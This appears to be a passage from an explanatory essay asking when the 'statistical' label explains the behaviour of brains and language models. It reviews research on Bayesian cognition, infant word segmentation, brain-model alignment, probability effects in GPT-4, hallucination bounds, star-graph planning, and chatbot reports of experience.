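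Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), argue that in much of the Bayesian literature, researchers can alter the prior (what a person expects in advance), the likelihood (how the evidence relates to the possible causes) and the utility function (how bad each kind of error is) in many arbitrary ways until the model fits. They add that Bayesian theories rarely predict data better than the alternatives. In their view, an analysis of the ideal solution also leaves out many important constraints on the mind, which come from biology, evolutionary history and the algorithms the mind uses.

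*Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, by Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011), is less critical of the mathematics. Jones and Love object to what they call Bayesian Fundamentalism, which tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without psychological or neural processes. They compare this approach to behaviourism, which also set mechanism aside. In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, their response to commentators, they contrast it with Bayesian Enlightenment, which combines rational analysis with an account of mechanism.

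Many Bayesians deny that they are fundamentalists. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply that Bowers and Davis misdescribe how researchers use these models and don't test the approach against specific alternatives. They say that an optimal solution supports a teleological explanation, which explains behaviour by the purpose it serves. Bowers and Davis answer that, in practice, researchers treat a successful model as evidence both that the teleological explanation is right and that people are close to optimal.

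People often aren't close to optimal, at least when they state probabilities. For any two events, the probabilities should satisfy

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The probability that at least one of two events happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities minus the probability that both happen. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5, wind 0.4 and both together 0.3 should therefore give at least one of them 0.6, so an answer of 0.7 is off by 0.1. Ku and colleagues report that people's judgments break this rule systematically and that GPT-4's break it in similar ways. Both also tend to accept an argument as logically valid more readily when they agree with its conclusion. These similarities don't establish that the same mechanism is at work, because GPT-4 learned from text that people wrote and could have acquired these patterns of judgment without sharing the processes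 behind them.

Ku and colleagues consider a Bayesian model useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the system's departures from the ideal show what still needs explaining. That seems right, and it makes "the brain is Bayesian" much like "the model predicts the next token". Each can describe a problem and its solution well, but the steps that lead to the solution still have to be discovered. Jones and Love criticize psychologists who stop at the ideal solution, and their criticism applies equally to critics and enthusiasts of language models who stop at the training objective.

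### What do eight-month-olds compute?

Psychologists already use "statistical" as a neutral term when describing people. The best-known example comes from research on how infants find words in speech. Speakers don't pause reliably between words, so a baby who hears "pretty baby" has to work out that "pretty" is a unit and "tyba" isn't. One clue is that "ty" follows "pre" more consistently than "ba" follows "ty".

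In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996), Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether infants can use this clue by itself. They made up four three-syllable words and had a speech synthesiser repeat them in random order, in a monotone, with no pauses or stress, as in "bidakupadotigolabubidaku". The infants heard 180 words in two minutes. The only cue to where words began and ended was the transitional probability between syllables, which is a bigram probability with syllables in place of words. It was 1.0 inside a word, since "da" always followed "bi", and 0.33 between words, since any of the three other words could come next.

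Afterwards, each infant heard three-syllable strings one at a time, each repeated for as long as the infant kept looking at a blinking light. In one experiment, 24 infants listened to the words for an average of 7.97 seconds and to the same syllables in new orders for 8.85 seconds. Infants often attend longer to what is unfamiliar, so the difference suggests that they recognised the words. Another 24 infants took a harder test, which compared words with "part-words". A part-word joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another, so it had occurred in the stream, but less often than the words. These infants listened to the words for 6.77 seconds and the part-words for 7.60. Both differences are under a second but statistically significant, and other laboratories have since found similar effects many times.

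If infants compute transitional probabilities, they are doing what an n-gram model does, so "statistical" would describe this part of their language learning even when the word refers to the mechanism.

But the 1996 experiment doesn't show that infants compute transitional probabilities. *Structured Sequence Learning*, a review, notes that the words had also occurred more often than the part-words, so infants could have relied on frequency alone. *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, a 1998 follow-up by the same researchers, separated the two explanations by making two of the words twice as common as the others. Suppose the common words occur 90 times each and the rare ones 45 times. If one common word follows the other about half the time, the part-word that straddles them occurs about 45 times, as often as a rare word. The transitional probability at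 the word boundary inside the part-word is only about 0.5, while the probabilities within the rare word are still 1.0. In the experiment, infants could still tell the words from the part-words.

That rules out a bare count of triplets but leaves another explanation. In 1998, Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter described PARSER, a program that finds the words in such a stream without calculating any probabilities. It takes in a few syllables at a time and stores each group as a chunk. Chunks fade unless they recur, and they weaken one another when they share syllables. A chunk that straddles two words recurs less often than either word, and it weakens whenever the program recognises one of them. After a while, most of the remaining chunks are words. Forgetting and interference favour syllables that reliably occur together, so the chunks behave as if the program were tracking transitional probabilities.

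Later experiments with adults produced evidence for both sides. Ansgar Endress and Jacques Mehler (2009) designed streams in which certain "phantom words" never occurred, although each pair of syllables in them was as predictable as the pairs in real words. Listeners found words they had heard 600 times no more familiar than the phantoms, as one would expect if they had learned links between syllables but stored no whole words. In the same year, Caroline Giroux and Arnaud Rey compared two candidate mechanisms for human "statistical learning". One was a recurrent network trained to predict the next item, in this case a syllable, and the other was PARSER, a program that stores chunks. They tested how well adults recognised words and fragments of words after two minutes and after ten, and the results fitted PARSER better.

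The dispute is unresolved. A 2009 study, *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials*, found that newborns' brains separate the words in a stream of speech, but it leaves open whether they use "transitional probabilities or frequencies of co-occurrence". A later corpus study states its conclusion in its title, *Children Probably Store Short Rather Than Frequent or Predictable Chunks*.

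Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, recall that they borrowed the term from the title of a book on computational linguistics to describe their behavioural results. They had hypothesised that infants use transitional probabilities, and they now say that infants can also use the frequency of syllable pairs. Another review, *Statistical Learning Across Development*, credits their 1996 work with proposing a mechanism, but the term came to refer to the behavioural result, and thirty years later the mechanism is still unsettled. Researchers have found signs of statistical learning in so many parts of the brain that Aslin and Saffran wonder whether it has no dedicated circuit and instead reflects a general property of neurons, such as the strengthening of connections between cells that are active together.

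The term also does not imply that infants learn only surface statistics. Gary Marcus, who now criticises language models for tracking correlations between words, led a 1999 study in which seven-month-olds heard strings such as "ga ti ga". They could then tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", although every syllable was new, so they had learned a pattern that did not depend on particular syllables. Aslin and Saffran think a theory of statistical learning has to explain such generalisation, and report that infants generalise more broadly when they hear many different examples than when they hear few.

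### Do brains predict the next word?

Infants who segment a stream of syllables might be predicting or only remembering. To find out whether adults predict words as they listen, researchers compare their brain activity with the internal states of language models.

The most cited study of this kind is Ariel Goldstein and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers, such as its embedding in GPT-2, and fitted a linear formula to estimate the activity at each electrode from those numbers. They tested the formula on words they had not used to fit it. It worked both after each word began and for several hundred milliseconds before, as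 if the brain already represented the word. After the word began, activity also reflected how improbable the word was according to GPT-2. Embeddings that varied with context worked better than embeddings that were the same in every sentence.

Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word before it arrives, compare the prediction with the actual word, and represent words in context. This is the most direct support available for the strong version of the parity argument, at least for language.

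In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024), Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth accept that language models predict brain responses very well, but deny that this is because models and brains share the objective of predicting upcoming words. They compared many kinds of representation and found that skill at predicting upcoming words helped explain which ones matched the brain best, but that another property explained it better. Within a single language model, the internal states that best predicted upcoming words predicted brain activity less well than other states did. They suggest that a network trained on text discovers features of language that are useful for many purposes, and that brains use such features too, whatever purpose they learned them for.

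Antonello and Huth's argument concerns the match between models and brains in general, and doesn't explain why a word's embedding helps to estimate brain activity from before the word is heard. More recent work offers a simpler explanation than prediction, which is that neighbouring words are related. If someone says "happy birthday", the embedding for "birthday" carries information about "happy", so it can help to estimate the activity that "happy" caused, even if the brain didn't predict "birthday". Inés Schönmann and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility by applying the same analysis to things that can't predict anything, including the recorded sound of the speech, and found the supposed signs of prediction there too.

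Brains may still predict words. Since 1980, psychologists have known that a surprising word, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks", produces a distinctive electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after it appears. Brains are clearly sensitive to how well a word fits its context, but the response could come from a failed prediction or from difficulty combining the word with what came before. The evidence that brains learn language mainly by predicting the next word is considerably weaker than the evidence that language models do, because the models' training code specifies that objective.

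### Bodies, actions and data

Even if brains learn by prediction, they learn from different data. Researchers usually estimate that a child encounters no more than about 100 million words by the age of 13. A model trained on ten trillion words has had 100,000 times as many. The infants in the 1996 experiment learned something from only 180 words. Children also have years of sights, sounds and touch, so they may receive more information overall, though much less of it is language. This difference is good evidence that people and models don't learn in the same way, but weaker evidence about what either has learned by the end, because two students can master a subject with very different amounts of practice.

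Action is probably a more important difference. Friston and Parr stress that the brain samples its input as well as explaining it. Someone who can't make out a shape in the fog can walk towards it, and a toddler who wonders what a switch does can press it. In Pearl's terms, the toddler observes the result of her own intervention. During pretraining, a language model receives the same text whatever it predicts. It may learn about interventions from other people's reports, but it has no way to obtain a particular report that would settle a question. Post-training narrows this gap when a model runs programs or uses search tools, because its outputs then affect the input it receives next.

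Bodily needs are also hard to fit into a theory in which brains only predict. A person who wanted only to predict their sensations could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens. People don't do this for long, because they become hungry and bored. Defenders of the theory reply that a living body in effect expects to be fed and warm, so hunger is a prediction error that eating removes. But if every desire counts as a prediction, the claim that brains only predict is compatible with anything a person might do. A Bayesian model whose prior can take any value has the same problem. If desires don't count as predictions, brains do something besides predict, and the parallel with a base model is incomplete.

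A critic of language models can answer the parity argument by saying that models only predict, while people also act, want things and have bodies. This is a fair reply, but it no longer depends on prediction. It claims that understanding requires having a body, having needs or being able to act. The critic would have to defend that requirement, as in any exclusion argument, and consider models that do act in some sense, including those that control robots.

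The parity argument can't show that models understand anything, either. A weather-forecasting program predicts the next readings of its instruments and corrects itself when they arrive. This is closer to predictive coding than anything a chatbot does while it writes, yet few people think the program understands the weather. If people and forecasting programs both predict their input but only people understand it, something other than prediction must account for the difference. The same is true of any difference in understanding between people and language models.

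## When does the statistical label explain something?

Language models have often failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Calling them statistical doesn't explain this failure, though people sometimes treat it as an explanation, because they could also have called a correct count statistically likely. Grzankowski and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's tokens, which may be "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than single letters. Their explanation, unlike the word "statistical" alone, suggests a check, such as putting spaces between the letters to see whether the models then do better.

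A statistical explanation of a model's behaviour is more useful if it does three things:

- It predicts a result that a rival explanation does not predict.
- It specifies which statistics matter, such as how often a fact occurs in the training text.
- It tells us what change to the training or the task would alter the behaviour.

### Thirty is easier than twenty-nine

Ku and colleagues found that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list in 2023, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29. Someone who counts one letter at a time would find the two lists about equally hard. But people write "30" more often than "29", and this difference affected GPT-4's accuracy.

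In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predict such effects from the problem that pretraining solves. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) A language model has to find a probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output is the one with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the input. P(input | output) measures how well the input fits that output.

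Some tasks, such as decoding a cipher, have only one correct output. The cipher rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "stay" becomes "fgnl". For a coded sentence, P(input | output) is 1 for the correct decoding and 0 for every other sentence, so P(output) shouldn't affect the answer. But a trained network estimates P(input | output) imperfectly, so it may treat several sentences as possible decodings and be more likely to produce those with a higher P(output).

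In one test, the correct decoding was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose the network's estimate of P(input | output) is 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.01 for the wrong one, but "changed" is 500 times more probable in this context. Multiplying each estimate by the relative probability of its word gives a ratio of 0.9 to 5, so the wrong sentence gets about 85% of the probability. If "changed" had been correct, the same amount of error would have had almost no effect.

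The published version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models and eleven tasks. GPT-4 did much better when the correct answer was likely text:

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message in rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

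The likely answers were sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To make the unlikely ones, the researchers replaced some of the words and shuffled the result, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Each replacement had as many letters and tokens as the word it replaced. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of the words correctly in a separate test, so the problem with "strawberry" doesn't explain the gap.

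Only the Bayesian account predicts the gap between the two kinds of sentence. A model that applied a decoding procedure without error would do equally well on both, and a model that could not decode at all would fail on both.

The statistical account also predicts that an unlikely output should cause errors whenever the network is unsure of the answer, but that an unlikely input should do so only if the task requires experience with that particular input. In the experiments, the probability of the input made little difference on most tasks, but it made a large difference when the models had to give the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can work out from a name.

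Rare tasks should be harder too, because the network has trained on fewer examples of them. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used shifts of 1, 3 or 13, the three most common on the web, and fewer than 3% of those that used any other shift. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but could not multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. When it could not decode a message, it sometimes wrote a famous quotation instead. For one message with a shift of 10, its answer began "To be or not to be".

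McCoy and colleagues used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how probable each sentence was, so they couldn't adjust the prior afterwards to fit the results, which is what critics accuse some Bayesian psychologists of doing. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) isolates a prior in another way, by presenting random strings of letters as coded messages and asking models which shift produced them. No shift fits the letters better than any other, so a steady preference for 13, say, would have to come from the model.

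The explanation is less specific to next-token prediction than its name suggests. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely text, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. The results are therefore evidence that the frequencies in the training text matter, but not that predicting one token at a time matters. McCoy and colleagues also claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, and they explicitly don't claim that models can't do the harder ones.

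### Does the effect survive training for reasoning?

If pretraining causes these effects, other kinds of training should change them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to reason in many steps before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests o1 on some of the same tasks.

The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared in the initial tests of o1. It sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order. But when every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters, it did substantially better at alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, but used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second letters.

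The probability of the answer still affected o1's performance. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it generally used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because the model tends towards likely text as it writes its reasoning, or because it tends towards lines of reasoning that lead to likely answers.

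They conclude that o1 shows the influence of both kinds of training. This is plausible, but it makes o1 a weaker test of their account than GPT-4 was, because they could have credited the new training just as easily if the effects had vanished. OpenAI also hadn't published the details of that training, so outsiders couldn't predict how large the remaining effects should be.

Later results suggest that the gap between common and rare ciphers has narrowed further. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on seven-letter words, using all 25 shifts. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2% of the words, GPT-4o 79.5%, and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 98.4%. The o3-mini score leaves little room for lower accuracy on rare shifts. But the test words all came from the most probable group, so the experiment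 couldn't show whether unlikely answers were still harder. That question remains open for the strongest models of 2026.

The effect of frequency can also depend on how researchers test the model. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether base models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones as their words become rarer. On one set of sentences, which tests whether a verb can omit its object, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 87.0% with common words to 72.6% with very rare ones. When the researchers instead checked which sentence the models gave the higher probability, accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. Some other sets showed the opposite pattern. "Models do worse on rare text" is therefore too vague to predict the result of such a test.

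### Why do models invent birthdays?

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they fluently state falsehoods, such as the wrong birthday for a real person. Saying that a model "only predicts likely words" does not by itself explain this, because the description applies equally when the model states something true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes a slightly better argument, that a model which gives every string some probability must sometimes produce a false one. But this argument doesn't show whether that happens in one answer out of five or one out of a billion.

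*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) addresses the error rate by linking the task of writing statements to the task of classifying them as valid or invalid. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that reliably writes valid statements must implicitly separate them from errors. If the training data can't be used to tell the two apart, the model will make errors when it writes.

To see how the link works, suppose there are V true statements of some kind and E false ones, where E is much larger. Someone sets a test in which half of the statements are true, drawn as often as they occur in text, and half are false, drawn evenly from all the false ones. We can use a language model as the judge by accepting a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The judge can make two kinds of error:

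- It may accept a fraction x of the false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/E, so together they have a probability of at least x in its output.
- It may reject a fraction y of the true statements. If the model is calibrated, everything below the cut-off has a total probability of y in its output too. True statements can make up at most V/E of this, so false ones make up at least y − V/E.

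The judge's error rate is (x + y)/2, since each half of the test counts equally. Adding the two amounts of false output therefore gives

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E

Models rarely make spelling mistakes because correct spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, which makes it easy to recognize. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the hundreds of wrong ones.

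We can estimate how common this problem will be from the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. Suppose a corpus mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. The next birthday somebody writes about is in much the same position, so there is about a 20% chance that the model has never seen it.

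A judge that rejects every date for unfamiliar people will wrongly reject 20% of the true statements, or 10% of the test. The model's error rate should be at least about twice that, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the same figure for base models when 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data.

The argument above applies even when the training text is perfectly accurate, so repeating falsehoods from that text cannot be the only reason models make errors. By the same argument, mentioning each person's birthday several times should reduce errors, but adding more text might not if the new text mentioned many more people only once.

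The argument mainly assumes that the model is calibrated. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would state no falsehoods, but it would predict text badly, because writers nearly always follow "was born on" with a date. The experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base models are fairly well calibrated on short answers. The argument also assumes that new questions resemble the training text, that nobody can infer the facts from other facts, and that the model can't look them up.

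Reward training often damages calibration, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to today's assistants. They may state more or fewer falsehoods than it implies, depending on the reward. If a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing helps on average only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

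The bound concerns how often models state falsehoods, not which ones. Grzankowski and colleagues compare some hallucinations to a well-known memory experiment. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest" and "tired" often remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. Association may similarly explain why the facts a model invents tend to be plausible.

### Explaining behaviour without an algorithm

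Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. McCoy and colleagues use this example to show that the problem an animal has to solve can explain a difference in ability without explaining how either bird's memory works.

Their account of GPT-4's errors is of the same kind. They place their analysis at Marr's computational level and don't claim that a language model actually computes P(input | output) and P(output). Many procedures would produce the same pattern. A person who decoded a message letter by letter, misread a few letters and guessed the rest from context would also do better on sensible sentences. A program that searched a store of familiar sentences for the closest match would too. GPT-4's 13% on unlikely sentences is therefore evidence against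 an error-free decoding procedure, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 was looking up sentences.

The argument about birthdays is even more general, because it applies to any calibrated model, whether it stores n-gram counts or has internal machinery like the circles and heuristics that researchers found in studies of arithmetic. The bound would still hold for a particular transformer that met the assumptions, even if we knew everything about how it retrieves facts.

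### A shortcut through a star

Critics also use "next-token predictor" to explain why language models plan badly, often arguing that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing an error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this argument assumes the model has already learned to predict each token well. If it has, a program that checks its output and backtracks might repair the errors. They describe a different failure, in which training on next tokens prevents the model from learning to predict them well.

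Their task uses a star graph, which consists of several separate arms leading out from a central point. The model receives the links in random order, together with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small example:

Links: 5→1, 3→9, 7→3, 1→8, 9→4, 7→5. Start: 7. Goal: 8.

The answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only one link leads to 8, and it comes from 1. Only one link leads to 1, from 5, and only one leads to 5, from 7. Ordinary training makes this method hard to learn:

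1. The training program shows the network the correct answer so far and asks for the next token. When the network has to predict 1, it can already see 7 and 5.
2. The network can now find the answer by looking for the link that starts at 5. It can ignore the goal. The same trick gives it 8 once it can see 1.
3. The trick is simple, so the network learns it quickly and predicts these later tokens correctly. They then give it no further reason to learn the backwards search.
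4. Only the step from 7 to 5 still requires the goal. The network would have to learn the whole search from this one token, and a search with a single faulty step is usually no better than a guess, so training gives it little sign of progress.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the trick the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. They trained two transformers and Mamba, a network with a different design, on 200,000 examples. The networks fit the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did about as well as random guessing among the arms, with an accuracy of about 50% for two arms and 20% for five.

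When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks followed that arm to its end nearly every time, even when it didn't lead to the goal. Networks trained to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, were far more accurate. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the visible part of the answer with uninformative tokens, so that the trick no longer worked. Most networks then failed to learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, networks learned them and solved new problems too. These results count against other explanations, such as the networks being too weak for the task or having too little data.

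Networks that write the path in reverse are still next-token predictors. The label alone applies to both the networks that failed and those that succeeded, so it can't explain the difference. The more specific account can, because it identifies which tokens the network receives during training and which relation between them is easiest to learn. Unlike the accounts of GPT-4's errors and of birthdays, it also describes part of the algorithm the networks learned.

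A perfect next-token predictor would choose 5 as the first step, because that is the correct next token, so the result doesn't show that next-token predictors can't plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a similar problem affects story-writing, where an author may need to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict it will help to resolve, but they didn't test this. A model that writes out its working could list the path backwards before giving its answer. Reinforcement learning also removes the trick's advantage, because the model has to continue from its own first step and gets no reward if it follows the wrong arm.

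### Reports of experience

A chatbot can write that it feels anxious or is enjoying a conversation. When a person says such things, we usually treat them as evidence of how that person feels. There is another explanation when a language model says them, because its training text contains many descriptions of human experience and a good predictor of that text will produce similar ones.

Grzankowski and colleagues reject many arguments that try to explain away a model's apparent mental states, but they take the argument about consciousness more seriously. They think that training on reports of experience plausibly gives a complete explanation of how models produce such reports, and that this explanation competes with the idea that the models are conscious. A novelist can predict what someone with toothache would say without having toothache, whereas predicting the next word in a piece of logical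 reasoning may require drawing the inference.

One can also test the explanation. If it is right, models should describe experience in the terms people use, including some that can't literally apply to them, such as a knot in the stomach. Their reports should change with the text they are continuing, with more descriptions of fear in a ghost story than in a tax form. And a model trained on text without descriptions of experience should be much less likely to produce them. If it produced them anyway, imitation would be a poor explanation. Such a corpus would be hard to make, though, because almost every kind of writing refers to feelings and perceptions.

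During post-training, developers can reward a chatbot for denying that it has feelings, or for a warm manner that suggests it does. Its denials may therefore be as unreliable as its claims to have feelings.

The argument weakens the reports as evidence, but it doesn't show that the model has no experiences. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading isn't evidence of the room's temperature, but the room may still be at 20 degrees. To conclude that a model feels nothing, one would need a separate argument, for instance that experience requires a body.

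Learning words from other people does not by itself make a model's reports uninformative, since children also learn the word "pain" from others. A person's report of pain is informative because something in them, such as the effects of an injury, prompts it at that moment, and because we know from experience what injuries feel like. To make a similar case for a model, researchers would have to show that some internal state causes the report, and that changing the state changes the report even when the conversation stays the same. This would still show only that the model can report the state, not that the state feels like anything.

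A model's reports about its own knowledge are easier to check than its reports of conscious experience. If a chatbot writes that it is unsure of some dates, we can test whether those dates are wrong more often than its others. Training on human text explains why it can produce the words "I'm not sure". If it mostly uses them when it is likely to be wrong, imitation of the phrase alone doesn't explain that pattern. Researchers can't check reports of conscious experience this way because they don't agree on how to measure consciousness independently of those reports.
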